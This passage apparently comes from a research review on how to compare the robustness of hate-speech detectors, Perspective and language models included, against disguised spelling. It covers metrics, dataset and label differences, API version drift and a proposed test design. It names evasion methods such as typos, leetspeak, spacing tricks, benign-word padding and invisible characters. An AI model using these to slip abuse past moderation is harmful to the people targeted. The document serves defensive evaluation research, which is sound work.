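Without any training on these attacks, GPT-4 did about as well as the German model did after four rounds of such training. This is some of the best evidence that a newer model's advantage can come from more than familiarity with particular tricks. The evidence on spelling is more limited. Goldzycher and colleagues found that Perspective and OpenAI's service both missed many hateful texts with hard-to-recognise references to groups, including misspelled names. The 30 texts that every language model got wrong were all harmless.

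The comparison also favours GPT-4, because people had written or selected the texts to fool the German model. Llama Guard 2 had a similar advantage when it was tested on attacks on older classifiers. For a fair comparison, the same people would have to spend as long attacking GPT-4 as they spent on the German model.

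## Why can results from different datasets and years not be compared directly?

In 2018, one CNN+GRU detector had a hate-class F1 of 0.76 on normally spelled English tweets. In 2022, Perspective had an F1 of 0.344 on normally spelled German texts. The lower score does not show that detectors got worse, because the two tests used different languages, labels and shares of hateful texts. Scores under attack differ for these reasons and several others.

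### Models on unfamiliar datasets

Before attacking their detectors, Gröndahl and colleagues tested the six two-class models on one another's datasets. The table shows macro-averaged F1, with scores on each model's own dataset in bold. Each column heading names a model, with its training data in brackets. The last two columns show scores, calculated from the sizes of the datasets, for programs that ignore the text.

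| Tested on | Logistic regression (W) | Perceptron (W) | CNN+GRU (T1*) | CNN+GRU (T2) | CNN+GRU (T3) | LSTM (T2) | Flags nothing | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | **0.86** | **0.86** | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.10 |
| T1* | 0.37 | 0.38 | **0.70** | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| T2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.48 | **0.83** | 0.50 | **0.78** | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| T3 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.44 | **0.81** | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.15 |

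The models scored 0.70 to 0.86 on their own data and 0.11 to 0.51 elsewhere. Twelve of the 18 scores on unfamiliar datasets are lower than a program would get by flagging nothing. The three CNN+GRU models scored only 0.11 to 0.14 on the Wikipedia comments, so they must have flagged at least four in five of the harmless ones. This is puzzling for the model trained on T3, because it associated unknown words with harmless text. Gröndahl and colleagues do not explain this result, but they suggest more generally that the datasets may share too few words, or that different kinds of hate have different features.

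Scores depended more on the dataset than on the model design. When the team retrained four of the designs on every dataset, their scores on any one dataset differed by at most 0.07. Scores for one design, logistic regression on characters, ranged from 0.63 on T1* to 0.86 on W. If an old paper reports 0.65 on one dataset and a new paper reports 0.80 on another, the choice of dataset could explain the whole difference.

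### What counts as hate speech?

Gröndahl and colleagues also tested five of the models on the T1 tweets that raters had called offensive but not hateful. Four labelled between 60% and 77% of these tweets hateful. The fifth, CNN+GRU trained on T3, labelled only 11% hateful, mostly because over 40% of the words in an average tweet were missing from its vocabulary, and it treated missing words as harmless. For the two Wikipedia models, flagging an offensive tweet may not be a mistake, since their training labels marked personal attacks, not hate speech.

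Wunderlin had to fit four sources with different definitions under the single heading "hate speech".

| Source | Label counted as hate speech | Grounds named in the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Identity attack | "Identity", without a list |
| HASOC 2019 | Hate speech | Race, political opinion, sexual orientation, gender, social status, health and similar |
| DeTox | Hate speech | Political attitudes, religion, sexual identity and others |
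| RP-Crowd | Racism or sexism | Origin, ethnicity, nation; gender |

HASOC's definition gives "all poor people are stupid" as an example of hate speech. Under RP-Crowd's labels, the same sentence is neither racist nor sexist, so flagging it in a newspaper comment would count as a false positive. Wunderlin acknowledges that counting only racist or sexist comments as hate speech leaves out attacks based on religion, sexuality or disability, and may therefore undercount the hate in that dataset. The count also depends on how many raters must agree. Wunderlin required two of the five, and few comments would have qualified under a majority rule.

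The choice of which labels count as hateful can change a detector's score more than any attack does. Counting HateMonitors' "offensive" label as hateful raised its F1 more than 25-fold, although the detector and the texts stayed the same.

Labels can also come from a classifier. In their 2026 review, Hartmann and colleagues describe researchers using Perspective's scores to label training data, then using Perspective again to evaluate the resulting models. This would be especially misleading for altered spelling. If Perspective gave "You are an 1d10t" a score of 0.2, the dataset would record the comment as harmless, and a new classifier that recognised the insult would be marked wrong.

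### One detector, three F1 scores

Even with identical labels, F1 depends on how many of the test texts are hateful. Let *p* be the share of hateful texts, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate. As shares of all the texts, the detector then has

- *pr* hits,
- *p*(1 − *r*) misses,
- (1 − *p*)*f* false alarms.

The harmonic mean of precision and recall is equal to twice the hits, divided by twice the hits plus the misses and the false alarms. Putting in the three terms gives 2*pr* / (2*pr* + *p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*f*), which simplifies to

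F1 = 2*pr* / (*pr* + *p* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Suppose a detector catches 60% of hateful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, and an attack then halves its recall to 30%. The first two rows of the table use the shares of hateful texts in Wunderlin's samples from HASOC and DeTox, and the third assumes a balanced dataset.

| Share of hateful texts | F1 before attack | F1 after attack | Retention ratio |
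|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% | 0.46 | 0.26 | 57% |
| 15.6% | 0.64 | 0.38 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.73 | 0.44 | 61% |

The same detector appears mediocre on one dataset and respectable on another. The attack also seems to lower the score more when hate speech is more common, by about 0.28 points on the balanced dataset and 0.20 on the first one. Dividing the drop by the clean score removes most of this difference.

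The results in Wunderlin's thesis fit the formula well. Both German detectors scored highest on DeTox, which Wunderlin attributes to its larger share of hateful texts. Across all three datasets, HateMonitors caught 39% of the hateful texts and flagged 16% of the harmless ones. If those two rates had been the same on each dataset, its F1 would have been 0.17 on HASOC, 0.35 on DeTox and 0.17 on RP-Crowd. The actual scores were 0.17, 0.32 and 0.18, so the share of hateful texts explains nearly all of the difference between datasets.

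The proportion of hateful texts explains less of the difference in Perspective's scores, which were 0.216 on HASOC and 0.312 on RP-Crowd, because hateful texts were about equally rare in both. The difference must come from the texts, the labels or chance. Chance could matter because each sample contained only about 40 hateful texts.

### Two sets of six attacks

Wunderlin describes the six 2022 attacks as the ones Gröndahl and colleagues used, but the two sets differ in ways that affect F1.

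| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Texts altered | Hateful ones only | All |
| Spaces inserted | One in each content word | At random; in a separate attack, after every letter |
| Words added | 10 to 50, in two separate attacks | Only "Liebe", after removing the spaces |
| Capitals and punctuation | The detectors removed them from every text | The attack programs removed them from altered texts |

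Because the programs of 2022 also altered harmless texts, they could raise or lower the false positive rate *f*. On Wunderlin's full set, where 213 of the 2,550 texts are hateful, the detector from the previous example has an F1 of 0.56 before the attack. If the attack cuts recall to 30%, it hides the same number of hateful texts whatever happens to the false positive rate, but F1 still varies. It is 0.32 if the false positive rate stays at 5%, 0.43 if it falls to 1%, and 0.17 if it rises to 20%.

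Both German detectors scored zero on the attack that puts a space after every letter. These scores cannot be compared directly with the 2018 scores for inserted spaces, because the 2018 study did not test an equivalent attack. Splitting "idiot" once, as "id iot", leaves most of its letter sequences intact, while "i d i o t" leaves only single letters. HateCheck's test of added spaces differs from both because it alters only one word.

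A model's average score depends on which attacks are included. Over the six separate attacks of 2018, character-based logistic regression had a mean F1 of 0.58, and CNN+GRU on T2 had 0.32. Without the two attacks that only added words, logistic regression's mean rises to 0.63 and CNN+GRU's falls to 0.20, which widens the gap between them from 0.25 to 0.43.

Capitalization could matter in German, where every noun begins with a capital letter. Wunderlin's programs converted the altered texts to lower case, while the clean texts kept their capitals. Every noun in the altered comments sent to Perspective was therefore misspelled, even without any other changes. Part of Perspective's drop could come from this alone, and nobody tested texts that were converted to lower case but otherwise unchanged. The effect may be small, because when Wunderlin altered a mock definition of "gender" to different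 degrees, the lower-case version with the lightest changes scored slightly higher than the original.

Text length may also have affected the results. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. A friendly word added to the end of a longer comment would not affect the score. Putting a space after every letter nearly doubles a comment's length, which could push its second half past this limit. The same attack program may therefore work differently on tweets and on long newspaper comments.

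### A service that changes without notice

An online service may give different answers for the same text from year to year, while a downloaded model does not. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues tested how much this mattered by rescoring old texts with Perspective, one such service. Some of the texts came from *RealToxicityPrompts*, a collection of about 100,000 sentence beginnings that researchers use to provoke language models into toxic replies.

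Perspective rated 21,744 of these prompts as toxic when the collection appeared in 2020, and 11,676 in February 2023. Pozzobon and colleagues describe this as a 49% reduction, though their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the changes look like corrections. The score for "Are you developing an IoT product" fell from 0.78 to 0.02, and the score for the beginning of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 to 0.11. The older version evidently gave high scores to some technical terms and foreign names. Three of the ten prompts with the largest increases contain a disguised or respelled swear word. The score rose from 0.15 to 0.64 for a prompt with a swear word buried in a string without spaces, from 0.21 to 0.91 for one with a phonetic spelling, and from 0.23 to 0.67 for one with an asterisk in place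 of a letter. These are selected examples, but they show that a later version gave the same text higher scores.

In April 2023, the team also rescored the toxicity ranking in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that then covered 37 language models. HELM has each model continue 1,000 prompts five times and reports the share of continuations that Perspective calls toxic. Each model was scored when it was added to the ranking, so the scores in different rows came from different versions of Perspective. Rescoring changed the toxic share for 13 models and the rank of 24.

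OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic. Its toxic share fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, but many other models had shares between those values. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell three places although its own share stayed at 0.101. These changes occurred without either model generating new text, when HELM had been online for only about six months.

A single correction factor cannot make old Perspective scores comparable with new ones, because the scores for different attributes changed by different amounts. Pozzobon and colleagues measured how far scores would have to move on average to turn the old distribution into the new one. The distance was 0.097 for toxicity and 0.189 for threats.

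Mixing versions can also distort a robustness score. In the tests of nine English sentences, the mean score in 2022 was 0.81 for the unaltered sentences and 0.53 after the "love" attack, so the retention ratio was 65%. Using the 2018 clean mean of 0.94 instead would have given 56% and overstated the attack's effect.

These changes affect many papers. In the review by Hartmann and colleagues, 140 papers used Perspective's scores to evaluate language models (61 papers), study online discussion (50) or filter training data (29). Perspective had no public version numbers, so readers usually cannot tell which model produced a result.

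### What the 2026 archive can replace

Once Jigsaw closes Perspective at the end of 2026, nobody will be able to test it on a new misspelling or check whether an old score was correct. Hartmann and colleagues have published an archive that preserves some of its scores, which they collected between 22 May and 28 August 2026. Perspective scored 95.7% of the records they submitted, and most of the records it could not score were in languages it does not support.

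The archive includes *RealToxicityPrompts*, Wikipedia comments from the project behind dataset W, and the tweets from T1. Researchers can use it to compare a new classifier with the 2026 version of Perspective on the same texts, at any threshold. Where earlier scores exist for those texts, researchers can also measure how much Perspective changed.

However, the archive cannot be used to run an adaptive attack, because such an attack needs a score for each new spelling it tries. The archive contains identifiers for finding the texts in the original datasets, but not the texts themselves. If a platform has deleted a post, its text may no longer be available, leaving only the score.

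The archive also doesn't identify which version of Perspective produced each score. Hartmann and colleagues recorded the time of every request because Perspective does not report which model answers it. If Jigsaw updated the model during those three months, the 77 datasets were not all scored by the same version.

Replacing Perspective with another online service could cause the same problem. For example, OpenAI offers its moderation model under a name ending in "latest", and Hartmann and colleagues point out that the model behind that name may change.

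### Familiar sentences and unfamiliar slang

Testing older and newer models on the same texts avoids differences in labels, domain and the share of hateful texts. But the older and better known a test is, the more likely newer models are to have learned its answers in training.

Suppose a detector recognises half of all altered texts that are new to it, and its training data included 40% of a public test set. If it gets all of the familiar texts right, it will score 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%. It will seem much better than an older detector that had seen none of the test set and scored 50%, although both would do equally well on a new test.

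The retests of Perspective's nine sentences carried the risk that the sentences were already in its training data, since the service could store what people submitted. Hartmann and colleagues switched storage off for every request when they built their archive. A repeat of Wunderlin's German experiment could have the same problem, because the later German detector GELECTRA was trained on the same three datasets that Wunderlin used. Anyone testing it on Wunderlin's 2,550 texts would first have to make sure that none of them had been in its training data.

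New test texts create the opposite problem because they contain words that older models could not have learned. The DeTox tweets date from 2021 and include terms such as "Querdenker" (lateral thinkers), a name for German opponents of pandemic restrictions. HateMonitors was built for a 2019 competition, and its training posts did not contain such vocabulary. Its F1 on DeTox was 0.03 below the value predicted from its overall error rates. New slang might explain the gap, but so might differences in labels or sampling. For the same reason, if an old detector scores lower on recent abuse, that does not show that people have become better at disguising words.

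### Results that would not come back

Even the same model can give different results on the same texts. HateMonitors represents each text with 1,792 numbers, 768 from BERT and 1,024 from LASER. In Wunderlin's rerun, the LASER numbers differed slightly from the original ones, and the hate-class F1 on the HASOC test texts was zero instead of the reported 0.04.

The difference is smaller than it sounds because HASOC's test set has only 41 hateful posts. A detector that flagged nine posts and was right about one of them would have an F1 of 0.04. If it missed that post too, its F1 would be zero. A tiny change in the calculation can therefore look like a change in the model's ability.

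Gröndahl and colleagues had a larger failure of this kind in 2018 with the LSTM's published score. They did not publish their own attack programs, which could help people evade detectors, but offered them to genuine researchers on request. This was a reasonable precaution, but a later team without the code has to rebuild the attacks from their description. Even the original code can produce different texts each time, because the typos and inserted spaces are random.

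### Comparisons that survive

Most of these obstacles disappear if researchers test the models on the same texts, alter those texts in the same way, and record which version of each model they tested. The main comparisons meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Comparison | Same texts | Same alterations | Versions recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| English detectors of 2018 and German detectors of 2022 | No | Some | In part |
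| Perspective on the nine sentences, 2017 to 2018 | Yes | Yes, by hand | Test dates only |
| Perspective on the nine sentences, 2018 to 2022 | Yes | Yes, "love" attack | Test dates only |
| HateCheck, detectors of 2020 and 2025 | Yes | Yes | In part |
| HateBench and its repeat in 2026 | Yes, 120 texts | Same attack programs | Yes, except for Perspective |
| Korean recurrent networks and transformers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

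The comparison in the first row does not meet the first condition, so the two largest sets of attack results provide little evidence about whether models became more robust between 2018 and 2022. The Korean experiment meets the conditions best because one team tested every model on the same altered texts. However, it compares model designs, so it cannot show how any one service changed over time.

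The archive allows a further comparison because it includes all 3,728 HateCheck texts. In December 2020, Perspective recognised 76% of the 760 hateful texts with altered spelling. Anyone can calculate the 2026 figure from the published scores, using the same "identity attack" score and threshold of 0.5. Doing the same for HateCheck's harmless texts would show whether Perspective had begun to flag more of everything.

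## How should progress across model families be measured?

Even when models are tested on the same altered texts, the choice of metric can decide which one looks most robust. The table shows three hypothetical detectors tested on equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, first with normal spelling and then with altered spelling. Detector A misses most hate speech, B does well on normal spelling but loses a third of its recall when the spelling is altered, and C flags almost any text that looks strange.

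| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, normal spelling | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate, normal spelling | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Recall, altered spelling (attacked score) | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| False positive rate, altered spelling | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Absolute drop in recall | 0.02 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Retention ratio | 90% | 67% | 119% |
| Attack success rate | 10% | 33% | 0% |
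| AUC, altered texts | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.53 |

The attack success rates are based on the assumption that altering a text never helps A or B catch it and never causes C to miss it. The AUC is based on the assumption that the detectors answer only yes or no, in which case it equals (1 + recall − false positive rate)/2.

### What each measure gets wrong

C ranks first on attacked recall, absolute drop, retention ratio and attack success rate, although it flags 90% of the altered harmless texts. A tester who altered only the hateful texts would miss these false positives. Among the other detectors, A has the smallest drop, the highest retention ratio and the lowest attack success rate, because it catches so little hate speech that an attack can barely lower its recall.

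B ranks first only on AUC, which ignores the threshold at which a website acts. AUC also inflates retention ratios, because random guessing scores 0.5. Wunderlin reports that the AUC of Google's new model, apparently the byte-level one, fell from 0.861 on normal comments to 0.587 when a program altered half the letters. The model kept 68% of its AUC but only 24% of its lead over guessing (0.087 of 0.361).

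Recall at a fixed false positive rate is closer to what a website needs to know. The tester sets each detector's threshold so that all of them flag the same share of harmless texts, say 5%, and compares how much hate speech they catch. But if the tester sets the threshold using normally spelled harmless texts, C still has the highest recall, at 0.95. Using altered harmless texts would reveal C's weakness, but no website could apply that threshold, because it doesn't know in advance which comments will have altered spelling. It seems best to set the threshold on normal text, keep it fixed, and report both recall and the false positive rate on altered text.

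Another problem with attack success rates is that they count the texts a detector stops flagging after an attack but not the ones it starts flagging. In Wunderlin's experiment, typos made HateMonitors stop flagging 58% of the texts it had originally flagged, but the number of hateful texts it caught fell by only 13%.

The success rate also depends on how good the attack is. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examines five published attack programs, including TextBugger and DeepWordBug, which keep editing a text until the model's prediction changes. It concludes that the reported success of such attacks is exaggerated, that they are easy to thwart, and that they don't probe a model deeply enough. The success rate may therefore overstate a model's weakness, or be low only because the attack was poor.

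Each of these measures can also change with how much the text is altered. *Beyond Surface Cues* (2026) gives an example from a different task, telling machine-written Korean essays from human ones. On clean essays, the transformer XLM-RoBERTa beat KoLingProbe, a detector based on linguistic features. XLM-RoBERTa fell to near chance once the typo rate passed 3%, and KoLingProbe was ahead from about 4%. Testing only at a 1% typo rate could therefore have favored a different model than testing only at 5%.

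That experiment added typos only to the machine-written essays, so XLM-RoBERTa's performance may have collapsed because the model associated typos with human writing. Still, the crossing is a good reason to publish results for every level of alteration instead of a single average.

### Retention ratios from 2018 and 2022

Retention ratios are tempting for comparisons across years because they seem to cancel out differences in clean scores. The table shows these ratios for the hate-class F1 scores published by Gröndahl et al. and Wunderlin.

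| Detector | Clean F1 | Typos | Leetspeak | Spaces removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, logistic regression on characters, Wikipedia comments | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| 2018, CNN+GRU on words, T2 tweets | 0.76 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| 2022, Perspective, German texts | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.48 |

Perspective in 2022 appears to have handled typos much better than the 2018 word model and nearly as well as the character model, but it appears to have handled leetspeak worse than either. The leetspeak result at least shows that a commercial service could still fail completely on an old evasion method in 2022.

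The typo column does not show a trend, because its direction depends on which 2018 detector we choose. The seven detectors from that year had ratios of 0.80, 0.73, 0.72, 0.60, 0.57, 0.36 and 0.33, so Perspective's 0.70 falls in the middle. The 0.72 belongs to the CNN+GRU model on T1*, which had a clean F1 of only 0.43 and so has the same advantage as detector A.

The ratios also lack a common zero point. A program that flagged every text would have an F1 of about 0.21 on the Wikipedia comments, 0.48 on T2 and 0.15 on Wunderlin's texts, because the share of hateful texts differs. Perspective's attacked score of 0.241 was above the level for its dataset, while the CNN+GRU model's 0.27 was well below the level for its own. Perspective's score of 0.48 for removed spaces is also partly misleading, because it flagged more than half of the harmless texts in that test.

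Dividing by the clean score also does nothing about the differences in language, labels and attack programs between the two studies.

### Is the model above the line?

Image recognition researchers have run into the same problem. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) compare a model that scores 0.80 on a standard test and 0.75 on a harder one with a model that scores 0.90 and 0.76. The second model does slightly better on the harder test, but its score drops much more, so they would call the first more robust.

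Taori and colleagues tested 204 models under 213 conditions. On several of the harder tests, they found that a model's accuracy on the standard test predicted its accuracy on the harder one very closely. This gives a better question than how far a model falls, namely whether it does better than other models with the same standard accuracy. They call the difference *effective robustness*:

ρ = attacked accuracy − β(clean accuracy)

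Here β(*x*) is the attacked accuracy we would expect from an ordinary model whose clean accuracy is *x*. To find it, the tester first converts the clean and attacked accuracies of many ordinary models into log odds, logit(*x*) = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 1, where a single percentage point means more (going from 98% to 99% halves the errors). The tester then fits a straight line with slope *w* and intercept *b* through the models and converts the result back:

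β(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w* · logit(*x*) + *b*)))

A model above the line has positive effective robustness, and a model on the line is about as robust as its clean accuracy suggests. For a set of harder image tests, *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) reports a slope of 0.76, an intercept of −1.49 and a correlation of 0.99. A model with a clean accuracy of 76% should therefore average about 35% on the harder tests.

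In an invented example for toxicity classifiers, the slope is 0.8 and the intercept is −1. A clean accuracy of 0.90 has log odds of 2.20. Multiplying by 0.8 and subtracting 1 gives 0.76, which converts to an expected attacked accuracy of 0.68.

| Invented model | Clean | Attacked | Drop | Retention ratio | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 82% | 0.80 | −0.02 |
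| Q | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 80% | 0.68 | +0.04 |
| R | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 75% | 0.53 | +0.07 |

Model P has the highest attacked score, the smallest drop and the highest retention ratio, but its attacked score is slightly lower than we would expect from its accuracy on unaltered text. R is last on all three measures but has the highest effective robustness, which is the attacked score relative to that expectation. P is still the best choice for a moderator, but R deserves a closer look from a researcher who wants to know which design resists altered spelling.

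Measuring effective robustness can change the interpretation of a result. *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) compares a modified RoBERTa with the ordinary version on 3,000 tweets. With 15% of characters deleted, the modified model had an F1 of 79.64%, a drop of 18.89 points, and the ordinary one had 76.17%, a drop of 21.32. Adding the drops back gives clean scores of 98.53% and 97.49%, so the modified model's gap to a perfect score was already about 40% smaller before the attack. In log odds, its lead was 0.55 on clean tweets and 0.20 on altered ones. If the line relating clean and attacked scores for such models had a slope above about 0.37, the clean lead would be enough to explain the lead under attack. Nobody has measured that slope, so it remains unclear whether the modification adds robustness beyond what the higher clean score predicts.

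The Korean experiment by Yu and colleagues tested six models on the same texts, so such a line can be roughly fitted to its results. The models' F1 scores on clean texts and on texts with 90% of the words altered have a correlation of only 0.77. The old recurrent BiLSTM lies 0.03 above the line and the BERT pretrained on online comments lies 0.02 above it, while the multilingual transformer lies 0.04 below. DeBERTaV3, the newest design, is almost exactly on the line, so its score on the altered texts is about what would be expected from its clean score. Six models are too few to trust differences this small, especially since each model's own scores were used to fit the line.

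Taori and colleagues fitted their line to 78 ordinary models. An easy way to get more points is to train the same designs on smaller portions of the data, as Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) did in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. For hate speech, the test set should contain equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, because otherwise a model could reach a high accuracy by flagging nothing.

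Shi and colleagues also found a weakness in the method that affects comparisons between model families. They compared image models trained on two collections of photographs, and each group looked more robust when clean accuracy was measured on the other group's collection. A model does worse on an unfamiliar clean test, which lowers the score the line predicts for it under attack and makes its actual score look better by comparison. A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments would likewise look more robust than it is if the clean test used only tweets.

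Their remedy is to measure clean accuracy on a test set for each kind of training data and predict attacked accuracy from both:

β(*x*, *y*) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*w*₁ · logit(*x*) + *w*₂ · logit(*y*) + *b*)))

In one comparison, this method reduced the apparent effective robustness of a group of models from 3.9 percentage points to 0.6. It is hard to apply to large language models because their developers seldom disclose their training data, but testing on both tweets and longer comments would be a reasonable start.

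Effective robustness can also increase when a change makes a model worse. In one video test, image models with adversarial training lay 6.7 points above the line on average, but they were 8.5 points less accurate on the harder frames than comparable models without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report *relative robustness*, the attacked accuracy of a modified model minus that of the original, and consider a defence useful only if both measures are positive.

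The linear trend between standard accuracy and accuracy on harder texts can fail if the tester picks texts because they fooled one particular model. Taori and colleagues saw this with photographs that ResNet-50, an older model, had misclassified. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on these photographs, while among more accurate models, each extra point of standard accuracy brought at least eight points on them. Something similar happened with Swag, a reading test filtered to be hard for the models of the time. The best model scored 59% when the test appeared, and BERT scored 86% two months later. The sentences altered to fool Perspective in 2017 have the same weakness.

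### What nine sentences can prove

A measure also needs a margin of error. Testers put the same nine sentences through Perspective in 2018 and 2022, which makes them a useful example of how to calculate one. At a threshold of 0.5, Perspective caught none of the nine under the "love" attack in 2018 and seven in 2022.

If updates to Perspective had no consistent effect, each sentence whose label changed would be equally likely to change in either direction. The chance of all seven going from missed to caught would be 0.5^7, or 1 in 128. Doubling this to allow for seven changes in the opposite direction gives an exact two-sided *p* of 0.016, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

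Two of the seven scores were exactly 0.50. If a site flags only scores above 0.5, there are five changes and *p* rises to 0.06. The table repeats the calculation for other thresholds and for the scores themselves.

| What counts as a change | Sentences that changed | Two-sided *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Any rise in the score | 9 | 0.004 |
| Reaching 0.4 | 8 | 0.008 |
| Reaching 0.5 | 7 | 0.016 |
| Passing 0.5 | 5 | 0.06 |
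| Reaching 0.6 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Reaching 0.7 | 0 | 1 |

Depending on the threshold, the same scores can count as strong evidence or none, so someone who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could pick either result. This test cannot produce a p-value below 0.05 with fewer than six changes.

Even the smaller *p*-values overstate the evidence because their calculation assumes the sentences are independent. Most of the sentences share the same two insults, so one improvement in the model could have changed several labels at once.

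Small specialised tests are a common problem. *Dynabench* (2021) warns that test sets built to probe a particular weakness can give unstable results and often lack statistical power. The main remedy is to use more texts, but testing both models on the same texts also helps. Suppose an old model catches 500 of 1,000 altered hateful texts and a new one catches 560. If each model was tested on a different set of texts, the 95% interval for the 6-point gain runs from about 1.6 to 10.4 points. If both were tested on the same texts, we can look only at the texts where they disagree. If the new model caught 100 texts that the old one missed and missed 40 that the old one caught, the interval narrows to between about 3.7 and 8.3 points.

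This calculation needs 1,000 separate texts. Ten altered versions of each of 100 comments would give much less information, because a model that recognises one version will often recognise the others. In that case the tester should calculate the interval by repeatedly drawing random samples of comments, keeping all versions of each comment together.

### Designing a better test

A test that avoided most of these problems would take eight steps.

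1. **Collect the models.** The test needs downloadable detectors from each generation, such as a word model, a character model, a BERT, a byte-level model and several language models, along with current commercial services. The researchers should test each detector as released, which shows what users actually had. They should also retrain the downloadable ones on a common set of comments, which shows what the design contributes. Including several sizes of each model would help, because Gupta and colleagues found that larger models were generally better but sometimes lost 10 points on a particular test compared with the next size down. Perspective can take part only until it closes.

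2. **Write new texts and have people label them.** Adding a second set of older texts would balance the risk of familiar test data against that of unfamiliar slang. Becker and colleagues disagree about the need for human labels. They argue that a large collection with some labelling errors is better than a tiny, perfect one, and used GPT-5-mini to label theirs. However, its errors were uneven. Measured against human labels, its F1 was 0.96 for texts about Christians but only 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.76 for texts about Black people. Labels from a language model could also favour detectors built on similar models, so human labels seem worth the cost in a test that compares families.

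3. **Set the thresholds.** The researchers choose each threshold so that the detector flags 5% of a separate set of normally spelled harmless texts, and then leave it alone. With 1,000 such texts, the margin of error on that 5% is about 1.4 points either way. A language model that answers only "hateful" or "not hateful" has no threshold to adjust, but the researchers can measure its false positive rate and set the other detectors to match.

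4. **Alter the texts by degrees, and check that people can read them.** The lightest level might change one key word, and the heaviest most of the text. If the alterations are random, the researchers should repeat them several times, as *Beyond Surface Cues* did with five random versions. People who have not seen the original then try to write each text out in normal spelling, and the main results include only levels at which nearly all of them succeed. A model's success is no guide to readability. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation*, found that many language models still performed well when nearly every word was scrambled and the text was almost unreadable to humans. Invisible characters do the opposite, changing what a model receives while the text looks normal to a reader. Programs also shouldn't supply all the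 alterations. In the image tests, resistance to artificial distortions was a poor guide to performance on naturally different photographs, with a correlation of only 0.24, so the test should include misspellings that people have really used.

5. **Alter harmless texts in the same way.** Each insult should have a harmless partner with the same alteration, such as "You are an 1d10t" and "You are an art1st". Gupta and colleagues recommend a strict way of scoring such sets, in which a model gets credit only if it labels every member correctly. A detector that flags all strange spelling would score zero, and so would one that flags nothing. They note that a single expert can write about 1,000 examples of this kind in a week.

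6. **Keep some attacks back.** At least one type of alteration should stay secret until the researchers have finished all training and chosen all thresholds. A separate adaptive attack then starts afresh against each model, because texts that fooled an old model say little about a new one. Every model should face the same number of tries, and the results should show how much hate speech it still catches after one, ten and a hundred of them.

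7. **Fix the conditions for language models.** The researchers should choose the prompt in advance, record the exact model version and settings, ask each question more than once, and decide beforehand how to count unusable answers. They also need to report how much help each model received. In *MMBERT* (2025), researchers compared trained detectors with commercial language models on the same disguised Chinese hate speech, which is the right kind of comparison. But they appear to have selected the settings of the trained detectors by their results on the test set, while the language models got only two examples, both in normal spelling. Their own detector led the best earlier one by 8.4 points on disguised texts and by 1.6 and 3.6 points on two ordinary collections. This is a useful comparison between two trained detectors, but it is much harder to tell from such a test whether training beats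 a general-purpose model.

8. **Publish the whole curve.** For each model and level of alteration, the results should give recall and the false positive rate, with paired intervals for the differences between models. AUC and effective robustness can go alongside them. The researchers should also release their labels, scores and thresholds, and the code that produced them, keeping the attack programs for people who have a good reason to use them. When Becker and colleagues repeated the *HateBench* study, the released material did not include the code for choosing thresholds and running the detectors, so they had to write it again.
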